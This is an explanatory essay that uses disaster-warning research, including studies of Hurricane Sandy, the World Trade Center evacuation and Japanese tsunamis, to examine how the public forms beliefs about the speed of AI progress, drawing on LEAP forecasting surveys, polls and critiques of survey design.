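# How the public forms beliefs about the speed of AI change, judging from disaster warning research

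## How people respond to warnings, and how AI differs from a storm

Disaster warning researchers study what people do between hearing of a danger and either acting on it or staying put. Sociologists, psychologists, geographers and emergency planners have worked on this since the 1950s. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers, researchers and journalists now give the public something like a warning when they say that machines may soon do much of the work that people do. Each listener ends up with an AI timeline, an often vague belief about when AI will reach some level of ability or effect. Disaster researchers have a detailed account of how people form such beliefs about a flood or a hurricane. Applying it to AI is mostly an analogy, and parts of the analogy are weak.

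Research on Hurricane Sandy, which reached the New Jersey coast on 29 October 2012 and flooded parts of New York City, is a good example of the field's different methods. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* (Brown, Parton and colleagues, 2016) uses interviews that city health staff held with 420 adults in flooded districts about six weeks after the storm. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018) reports a telephone survey of 538 coastal residents, conducted while the storm was still approaching, about what they expected and intended to do. *Sometimes da #beachlife ain't always da wave* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2018) analyses the tweets of 53 people in one neighbourhood under an evacuation order.

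Other researchers use simulated storms. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes a web simulation in which participants watch a hurricane approach, consult the media, hear neighbours' opinions and say what they would do, while the experimenters control the information they receive. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018) describes experiments on phone alert messages. In these tests, telling people what to do and how much time remained did most to help them understand the message, believe it and decide how to respond.

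Each method has a weakness. People's memories change after a disaster, especially once television has shown the damage. Fewer than one in ten of the calls that Milch and colleagues report on led to a completed interview. Stated intentions are also unreliable. Before the evacuation orders for Sandy, almost 60% of residents in threatened areas said they would leave if ordered, but the figure fell below 40% once the orders came.

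### From hearing to acting

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) gives the standard account of how people respond to warnings. The review was written for nuclear accidents but draws on research into floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and chemical spills. A warned person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, concludes that it applies to them, decides what to do and does it. A resident of Far Rockaway, a low-lying part of Queens that was entirely inside the city's Evacuation Zone A, would have encountered these steps as follows.

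Late in the morning of 28 October, Mayor Michael Bloomberg ordered everyone in Zone A to leave. People had little trouble hearing about the order. Of the 53 people Demuth and colleagues studied, four tweeted about it within a minute and more than a fifth within three hours.

Understanding a warning means attaching a meaning to its words, which may not be the meaning the sender intended. Mileti and Peek note that some people interpret a 50% probability as nearly certain and others as rather unlikely. Before Hurricane Sandy, most coastal residents misunderstood the kind of danger they faced, expecting mainly wind when the main threat was water.

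Belief is the judgement that the warning is true. One Far Rockaway man talked to a neighbour who had sat out Hurricane Irene the year before and did not seem worried. Another resident became frightened only after finding that a shop that had stayed open through Irene was closed.

A person can believe all of this and still not feel concerned. Personalisation is the step from "there is a danger" to "it threatens me", and several of the tweets show people stopping just short of it because their block never floods or they live on the second floor. People who did feel threatened had to decide on a protective action, something they could do to reduce harm. One had a baby to pack for. Another could think of nowhere to go but a father's house, which was also by the water. The last step is carrying out the decision. In the survey that Brown and colleagues analysed, 24% of residents left before the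 storm, and another 25% left during it or afterwards.

The deaths from Hurricane Sandy show why it helps to separate the steps in responding to a warning. In *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy*, Casey-Lockyer, Heick and colleagues (2013) counted 40 drownings. Twenty of these people drowned in flooded homes in New York, and 18 of the 20 had home addresses in Zone A. Red Cross volunteers noted some of the reasons people stayed: one person thought Irene had been mild, one feared looters, and one had no transport. Only the first reason is a failure to see the danger, and a more frightening forecast would not have helped the person without transport to leave.

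People go through the steps again whenever new information arrives, and they seek out more by phoning relatives and checking other channels. Researchers call this period of checking and talking "milling". Demuth and colleagues found that as the storm approached Far Rockaway, people's fear rose and fell rather than climbing steadily, changing as they took in news, joked, prepared and looked out of the window.

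### What the Protective Action Decision Model adds

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) keeps much of this sequence and specifies its inputs, which include official warnings, environmental cues and social cues. Environmental cues are sights, sounds and smells of the hazard itself. In Far Rockaway, these included the smell of salt water indoors and the street flooding through the drains before any rain had fallen. Social cues come from watching other people, such as neighbours boarding up windows.

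A person forms three sets of perceptions from these inputs. The first is about the threat, chiefly how likely it is and how it would affect the person's own life. The second is about whether the available protective actions work, what they cost, and how much skill, time and help they need. The third is about the people and organizations involved, which Lindell and Perry call stakeholders. It includes whether the mayor, for example, is knowledgeable and honest, and who is responsible for keeping the household safe.

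The second and third sets of perceptions matter because perceived danger alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Lindell and Perry report that it usually predicts protective action, but some studies found no relation, and sometimes the other perceptions mattered more. They acknowledge that the few studies testing the model's chains of cause and effect, such as from experience of a hazard to perceived risk to precautions, only partly supported them. Most people also don't follow every step in order. For example, they may leave home without any explanation if the source of the warning is very credible.

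### The same steps for an office worker

Suppose a clerk who handles insurance claims reads that AI may soon do most office work. The table lists the steps with shortened versions of the questions that Lindell and Perry attach to them. The last column shows what the steps would look like for the clerk if the sequence held for AI. It is inference and is not based on measurements of real clerks.

| Step | Question in Lindell and Perry | What the clerk has to settle |
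|---|---|---|
| Hear | None; exposure and attention come first | Whether the claim gets noticed among the day's other news |
| Understand | None; this is comprehension | Whether "most office work" means tasks or whole jobs, and whether "soon" means two years or twenty |
| Believe | Is the threat real? | Whether AI can do this, or somebody is selling software |
| Personalise | Do I need to protect myself? | Whether claims handling at this firm is part of "most office work" |
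| Decide | What can I do, and what is best? | Whether to retrain, save, change trade, press for a new law or wait |
| Act | Must I do it now? | Whether to pay for a course this year |

The cues also have counterparts in AI. A chatbot that drafts a good letter to a policyholder is an environmental cue, and so is one that invents a clause. A colleague who signs up for evening classes is a social cue. The search for confirmation has no obvious end, since there is always another article to read.

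### Where the comparison weakens

There is a reasonable case that the same sequence applies to AI. Mileti and Peek hold that people form perceptions in an emergency by the same process as in the rest of social life, and that the principles stay constant from floods to toxic chemicals. But the hazards on which they base this claim share features that AI lacks, and each missing feature weakens a different inference about AI.

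The plainest difference is that a storm warning can give a time and place of impact. By late morning on 25 October, forecasters expected Sandy to come ashore near New Jersey, and they kept to that forecast until it did. For AI, forecast dates vary widely even for a narrow milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports estimates of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by the evaluator METR. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. These are dates for a test result, so the clerk can't tell from them when anything will change at the insurance firm.

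Lindell and Perry write that when people don't know when or where a hazard will strike, they tend to stop seeking information, monitor the situation passively and put off precautions. Their example is an earthquake forecast that gives a 67% chance of a damaging quake within 30 years. The clerk is probably more like a Californian deciding whether to bolt a house to its foundation than like someone under an evacuation order. We can therefore learn little about AI from the finding that people move faster as impact approaches. Research on false alarms also applies only in part. A hurricane has hit or missed by a known day, but a prediction about office work can come half true, or come true late, and people may still disagree about whether it failed.

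Experts also dispute the hazard itself. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning about. People who hear both groups do not get the consistent message that Mileti and Peek recommend, and an honest messenger cannot give them one. Some of the loudest warnings also come from people who build the technology, whereas weather forecasters do not create the storms they warn about. These differences make it harder to diagnose normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of danger as part of ordinary life. Someone who dismisses a laboratory head's prediction may be agreeing with many experts, whereas a Zone A resident who dismissed the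 surge forecast was ignoring a settled expert view.

People may also welcome the change AI brings, whereas nobody in Far Rockaway stood to gain from the surge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews surveys in which AI researchers give non-negligible odds to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Karger (2026), in a working paper on the economics of AI, treats it as an open question whether any large gains would be broadly shared. The clerk might expect rapid change that affects them personally, and look forward to it. A calm survey answer is therefore poor evidence that a person has dismissed a warning or failed to personalise it.

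Finally, a household has no obvious equivalent of evacuating. The clerk can retrain, but AI may take over the new job too. Lindell and Perry stress that people's views of a protective action can predict their behaviour better than their views of the hazard, and for AI there is almost nothing to put in that part of the model. This matters most when applying the evidence about messages. Warnings work partly because they tell people what to do, so a message about AI without sound advice lacks one of the elements that the experiments tested. Many plausible remedies, such as regulation, are also collective, and studies of evacuation provide little evidence about those.

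### Speed, worry, policy and accuracy

Surveys about AI often measure worry or support for a policy rather than beliefs about speed. "Half of all claims work by 2030" is a forecast, which events can prove right or wrong. Worry is a feeling, and support for a policy is a preference that also depends on values and trust in government. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, find a similar distinction in how researchers use the term "risk perception". Some use it to mean a judgement of likelihood and consequences, and others a gut feeling of danger. The two can differ, as when someone feels at risk in a dark street while knowing the area is safe.

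The questionnaires measure some of these things separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) has separate scales for concern, including concern about one's own job, and for support for developing AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning its most advanced forms. None of these scales measures when respondents expect AI advances to happen. In the 2023 survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48.9% of respondents called AI development too fast, yet 71.0% supported government regulation to slow it down. Even the answer "too fast" doesn't show what pace a respondent has in mind, since someone who expects very little from AI for thirty years can still think it is moving too fast.

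Risk perception becomes more accurate when it moves toward the best available estimate, which can mean falling as well as rising, so heightened perception is not necessarily more accurate. Little of the alarm during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was accurate. Mileti and Peek report that more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to, and that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Before Hurricanes Sandy and Isaac in 2012, residents put the chance of hurricane-force winds at about five times the scientific estimate, but only 17% and 13% respectively expected any personal harm. Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, found a similar pattern among New Yorkers living on a floodplain, who overestimated the probability of a flood and underestimated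 the damage. A message that simply raised their fear would have corrected their estimate of the damage but made their estimate of the probability less accurate.

Something similar may hold for AI. The public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks is seven years later than the experts'. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also cites a comparison in which the US public rated society-wide risks from AI as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. If expert opinion is the standard, the public should expect faster change but be less alarmed about these risks. The size of the gap on software tasks also depends on the comparison group, since the public's date is nine years later than the superforecasters' date of 2028.

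## What the public expects of AI, and how accurate it has been

The American public generally expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. On forecasts whose outcomes are now known, even the experts mostly underestimated progress. The most detailed evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and a sample of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly monthly since June 2025. Most of its questions ask for numbers or dates that anyone can check later. The answers show what respondents believe will happen, but not whether they expect it to affect them.

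### Dates and scores from the LEAP panel

In the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was 2037, years later than the other groups' dates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what AI's time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and on this the groups nearly agreed. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

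The public's two median answers are hard to reconcile. Someone who held both would expect the time horizon to double in about eight months, and then to take about ten years to grow from three hours to eight. The medians may come from different respondents, so perhaps nobody believes exactly this. Still, the pattern suggests that people can accept a forecast of fast progress for the current year without expecting that pace to continue.

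LEAP has also tracked how expectations change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months the public's average rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

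The public's view of how much AI will matter hardly changed over those nine months. This does not show that people ignored the news, because the scale measures AI's effects on society. A person could accept that AI had become much better at mathematics while doubting that offices and hospitals would change much as a result.

The wave also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Under LEAP's demanding definition, a system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, with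 a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so the strongest evidence about the public's timelines concerns narrower milestones.

LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, covered many of these milestones. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. The public also expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. Experts expected 75%. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, the public expected driverless vehicles to provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%.

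The public's median forecast implied slower progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparisons, faster progress in 21%, and no statistically detectable difference in the rest. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal, so many members of the public expect faster change than many experts do. When an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert predicts faster progress only 16% more often than chance would produce.

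### Half of Americans say AI is moving faster than they expected

Opinion polls usually ask vaguer questions of more ordinary samples. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 US adults by dialling random telephone numbers between 19 and 23 March 2026. When asked how the pace of AI development compared with people's expectations, 51% said it was faster, 38% said it was about as fast, and 8% said it was not as fast.

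This is roughly what one would expect if most people had been underestimating AI, so it fits the LEAP results. It is weak evidence on its own, because the question doesn't measure what people expected beforehand. Someone who foresaw almost no progress and someone who foresaw rapid progress can both answer "faster". People also have to remember an expectation they may never have put into words.

Some respondents probably had no earlier expectation to compare with. In the same poll, 19% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI, yet only 4% gave no answer to the question about pace. So at least 15% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI but still compared its speed with what they had expected. These answers may be impressions people form when asked, and a different question could easily produce a different impression.

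The generation that reported knowing more about AI was no less surprised by its speed. In the poll, 64% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). Yet 54% of each group said AI was moving faster than they had expected. Men and women differed more, with 45% of men and 56% of women giving that answer.

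People can be surprised by how fast AI changed over the past year without changing their expectations for the next ten. The Quinnipiac poll took place near the end of the nine months in which the LEAP public's expected impact rose by 0.07 points. The two surveys used different samples, so it is unclear whether the people who were surprised left their forecasts unchanged.

### Why surveys give different answers

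Survey questions that sound alike can measure different things. Almost half of respondents in the 2023 survey described earlier said AI development was too fast, and half of those in the Quinnipiac poll said it was faster than expected. But someone who had always expected rapid progress, and dreaded it, would say AI was moving too fast but about as fast as expected.

Even when surveys ask for a number, small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 critique by Yarrow Bouchard, gives two examples. When the organization AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outdo people, the median date differed by 69 years depending on whether the question used the word "tasks" or "occupations". In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of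 human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown some everyday risks as examples.

One of the LEAP researchers replied that the extinction example reflects a special difficulty in measuring very small probabilities, and that tasks and occupations may not be the same thing. Both points are fair, but the second also makes public timelines hard to interpret. The insurance clerk faced the same ambiguity in "most office work". If specialists give dates decades apart for tasks and for whole occupations, a survey that doesn't specify one or the other will mix answers to different questions.

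The figures a survey gives respondents can also affect their forecasts. LEAP told respondents that generative AI was assisting with 2% of US working hours. The researchers behind that figure later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, the midpoint of the new range. The public's forecast of 10% for 2030 was five times the figure respondents saw, but only about two and a half times the revised one. They might well have forecast more if they had seen 4.1%.

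The most disputed LEAP question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard objected that no scenario described a near standstill. Seeing so much progress labeled "slow" might have raised respondents' idea of what was normal. The LEAP researcher answered that people had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less could still choose "slow". That is correct, but the scenarios could still have influenced people's answers. To find out, the institute would have to give some respondents a different version of them.

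The exchange also showed how much people disagree about what AI can already do. Some of those who discussed the question thought the slow scenario was close to AGI, while others, the researcher reported, believed it had already happened. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In mathematics, at least, progress has therefore already exceeded the slow scenario.

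The institute also misreported the answers. It originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows with an example why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel is 90% likely to call progress rapid if it is rapid, and 20% likely to do so if it isn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). A forecast of what the panel will say is thus not the expert's own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The actual question was even further from that estimate, since it asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability.

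The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design, saying that a question about the panel's future votes lets researchers score the forecasts, and that the error did not greatly affect the main findings. That seems right for the findings about dates and test scores, which rest on other questions. But the correction cannot establish how respondents understood the question. Titotal notes that at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Members of the public were asked the same question and probably found it no easier, so their answers are not a sound measure of how fast they think AI will progress.

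LEAP's public sample may also be unrepresentative. *Introducing LEAP* describes the roughly 1,400 members as largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers so that the sample resembles the US population. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few young people, but probably not for an unusual willingness to spend time on forecasting surveys. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused answers explained the public's slower forecasts. They compared members who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't show what people who would never join such a panel believe.

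Quinnipiac has the better sample, but LEAP is more useful on the speed of change because it asks better questions. They produce answers such as "2037", which can be checked against what happens, unlike "faster than I expected". LEAP's public figures are best read as the views of attentive Americans, and less attentive people might expect either slower or faster change.

### How the forecasts have turned out

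Before Hurricane Sandy, researchers could compare residents' expectations with a weather forecast that later proved sound, but experts' forecasts about AI have themselves been off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for LEAP, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

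The table compares LEAP's median forecasts with the outcomes. For FrontierMath saturation, it instead shows the share of each group that expected AI to score at least 90% by the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath saturated by the end of 2030 | 6% expected it | 23% expected it | Happened by September 2026 |
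| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | Not reached by 8 May 2026 |
| US working hours with AI assistance in 2030 | 10% | 18% | Not yet due |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | Not yet due |

The public most clearly underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for 2030 was a score of 50%, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, only months after the forecasts. By September 2026 the score was 94%, well above the median 2030 forecast of either group. Experts were closer than the public, but only 23% of them correctly expected saturation by 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

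The time horizon forecasts were also too low. On 8 May 2026, while the eighth wave was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in late October he thought that forecast was on track. If he is right, the public's date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks is probably far too late, and the experts' date of 2030 may be late too.

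AI researchers, like the public, missed the progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to one of these problems less than two years after the survey. LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

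Forecasters with strong records made the same error in an older tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. Three of the questions were about language models' test scores, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 9.7% chance and experts gave it a 24.6% chance. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

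A comparison group of educated members of the public was much less accurate than the tournament's participants, trailing the median participant by about as much as someone at the 3rd percentile trails someone at the 50th. That score covers all 38 questions with known answers, including ones on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it suggests the group was weak at forecasting in general and doesn't isolate its error on AI. Forecasters also don't underestimate every technology. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament expected far more progress in cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

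### Why the record may exaggerate the error

A tally made in 2026 of forecasts for 2030 can mislead, because only forecasts that were too low can fail this early. If someone predicts that AI will score 50% in 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 already shows that the prediction was too low. A prediction that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030, so any overestimates are still among the unsettled questions.

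Forecasts for a date that has already passed don't have this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a set of them. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasts were too low overall, but "almost everyone underestimated it" would exaggerate the error.

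Other forecasts for dates that have now passed were also too low. Todd reports that most LEAP participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average in all three LEAP groups. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasters therefore still underestimated AI after allowing for the timing problem, although the size of the error depends heavily on the test.

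Most of these questions are about what AI can do in tests, but people also mean other things by the speed of change. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. A member of the public who thought ordinary economic life would look much the same in 2026 would also have been right, even if they had badly misjudged AI's progress on FrontierMath. Revenue is an exception among the economic measures because it grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

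Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score than the panel's. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18 months. This gives some support to people who took the warnings seriously, and counts against the idea that experts were the safer guide on technical progress. But many of the leaders' boldest claims are too vague to score or not yet due. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but the quoted claim includes no test of intelligence that could show whether he was right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

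### What forecasters learned from being wrong

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than the public has. In 2022 they gave lower odds than experts to the AI progress that followed. In LEAP's first wave they still expected AI to have less impact than experts did. By the eighth wave they had closed most of that gap, and their predicted date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. The members of these groups and the questions differed between 2022 and 2026, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that forecasters who track their errors can move quickly from expecting some of the slowest AI progress of any group to expecting some of the fastest.

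Superforecasters also gave the earliest date on a question about their own work. LEAP's fifth wave, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, asked when AI would beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters. The question remains open because it asks when AI will beat them, but the public's date again looks late.

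The public's beliefs about technical milestones would therefore be more accurate if people expected faster progress. Even if they had adopted the 2025 expert median, they would often have expected progress to be slower than it was. The case for correcting beliefs about AI's wider effects is less clear, because nobody can yet score forecasts of its impact by 2040 or of when AGI will arrive. Accuracy on short-run questions may not help much in choosing between long-range views either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

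## Normalcy bias and the evidence for it

One possible reason for the public's low forecasts is normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of danger as part of ordinary life. Disaster researchers have used the term since the 1980s, mainly to explain why people stay put after a warning. They have good evidence that people usually try an everyday explanation first, but much weaker evidence that this is a mistake or that it explains why people fail to act. Existing surveys can't confirm that normalcy bias affects the public's forecasts about AI.

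### Where the term comes from

Kinateder and colleagues credit the term "normalcy bias" to Keizo Okabe and Shunji Mikami, who presented a paper in 1982 on the effects of a false warning of an earthquake in Japan's Tokai region. Japanese and American disaster researchers were then in regular contact. *Development of Collaborative Japan-United States Socio-Behavioral Disaster Research* (Quarantelli, 1982) describes a conference in Tokyo in December 1980 where Okabe and other Japanese researchers met a small American group.

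The American sociologist Thomas Drabek concluded in 1986, from a large inventory of disaster studies, that people first respond to a warning with disbelief. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, used the phrase "normalcy bias" in a summary of about three decades of fieldwork. Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information"), describes the Japanese version of the phrase as a translation from English that disaster specialists began using around 1989.

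In 1994 Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service, defined normalcy bias as underestimating how likely or disruptive a disaster will be. They paired it with an opposite error, "abnormalcy bias," which is underestimating how well the victims will cope.

These writers describe different mistakes, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. In Quarantelli's examples, people misidentify a noise or a tremor. Omer and Alon define the bias as misjudging how likely and how large a disaster is. Osanai stresses the belief that one will personally be all right, and treats it as a defence against stress. In the steps from hearing a warning to acting on it, the first two are failures to understand or believe the warning, and the third is a failure to personalise it.

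### How it is supposed to work

The process begins with an ambiguous sign. People hear a distant bang and think of a truck backfiring, or feel the house tremble and think of heavy traffic. According to Quarantelli, they treat warnings similarly, using any vagueness or inconsistency to choose the most hopeful reading. If the signs continue and point to a danger that is close, fairly certain and personal, people try to confirm it by asking others, especially those they are close to. They usually accept the danger only when others do too. People don't need this confirmation when the threat is obvious, such as a forest fire outside the house.

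Kinateder and colleagues suggest that mental shortcuts lead people to interpret a fire alarm as something ordinary. Most fire alarms are drills or faults, so people think of those when they hear one. Someone who decides early that it is a drill may then overlook fainter signs of a real fire.

A careful reasoner with no bias would do much of this, first dismissing an alarm, then hesitating, then accepting the danger as evidence builds. Suppose that 19 of every 20 alarms in an office are drills or faults, so an alarm alone means a 5% chance of fire. A worker then smells smoke, which is ten times as likely in a fire as in a false alarm. The smell raises the odds of a fire from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34%. A second, independent sign of the same strength, such as shouting on the stairs, raises them to 100:19, or about 84%.

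Leaving a building takes only a few minutes, so a worker who hears a fire alarm has good reason to walk downstairs even if the chance of fire is only 5%. To demonstrate a bias in belief, researchers would need to show that people's estimates of the danger rise more slowly than the signs justify. Measuring how long people take to leave is not enough, because someone can correctly believe that the alarm is probably a drill and still be wrong to stay.

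### The World Trade Center

The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 produced the largest body of evidence on delay. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, by Averill, Mileti and colleagues, was part of the official investigation and drew on telephone interviews with 803 survivors, 225 face-to-face interviews and five focus groups. One aim was to find out why people did not start to leave immediately. *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, a survey of 1,444 evacuees by public health researchers at Columbia University, estimates that 87% of occupants got out in less than two hours. Evacuation times varied widely, and the buildings' design did not fully explain the differences.

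Kinateder and colleagues compare several studies of what people in the towers thought was happening. In the Columbia sample, 70% said they left because they judged the situation dangerous. People who thought it serious had 3.78 times the odds of leaving with less delay. In another study, 1,139 occupants rated how serious the situation had seemed at first, and those who gave lower ratings had tended to wait longer. Both results are what we would expect if people delayed because they took the first signs to be ordinary.

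In a third analysis, however, Erica Kuligowski and Dennis Mileti found almost no direct link between perceived risk and delay in leaving either tower. They used the 803 telephone interviews and measured perceived risk by whether people had believed that others were in danger of being killed. They found this after adjusting for how many signs of danger people had noticed, which floor they were on, how much information they had sought and what else they did before leaving.

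The adjustments matter because people in different parts of the buildings saw and heard different things. People on lower floors reported perceiving relatively little risk, which one group of researchers attributed to an assumption that nothing extraordinary was happening. But people on higher floors generally perceived more risk, probably in part because they had stronger evidence of it. Someone who feels only a slight shudder may be reasonable to carry on working.

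The sequence also varied more than the theory suggests. In interviews with 252 occupants, Kuligowski found that some felt at risk as soon as they noticed the first signs, some only later and some never. A few in the first group became less worried when milder signs followed.

All of these people already knew what had happened when they described their thoughts, and several in one study could not remember judging the risk. The interviews also exclude anyone who died. Kinateder and colleagues point out that data of this kind can't show that perceived risk affected when people left.

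### Landslides and tsunamis in Japan

Osanai reports that over about five years, only 1% to 2% of the people who received landslide alerts in Japan evacuated, and attributes this partly to normalcy bias. But most people who receive such an alert probably never see a landslide, so some of those who stayed may have been relying on experience. Others may have had nowhere better to go.

The 2011 tsunami shows how hard it is to separate bias from missing information. In a random-sample survey in Sendai that September, Hashimoto and colleagues found that only 8% of residents had thought a catastrophic tsunami possible. But 31.8% of those who had not expected one never received the warnings. Their low expectations may well have been a mistake, but they could not have dismissed warnings they never received.

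The disaster also lowered people's perception of later risks. Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016) describes a survey of 1,036 people about a month after the earthquake, which the researchers compared with answers from 733 people in the same prefectures before it. One of the researchers, Oki, expected people to have become readier to flee from smaller tsunamis. The psychologist Kazuya Nakayachi correctly predicted the fall in perceived risk and attributed it to anchoring, which means judging a quantity against a value one already has in mind. A three-metre wave may sound less alarming to someone who has just heard about a far larger one. This looks like normalcy bias, but the cause is a recent extreme event rather than attachment to ordinary life.

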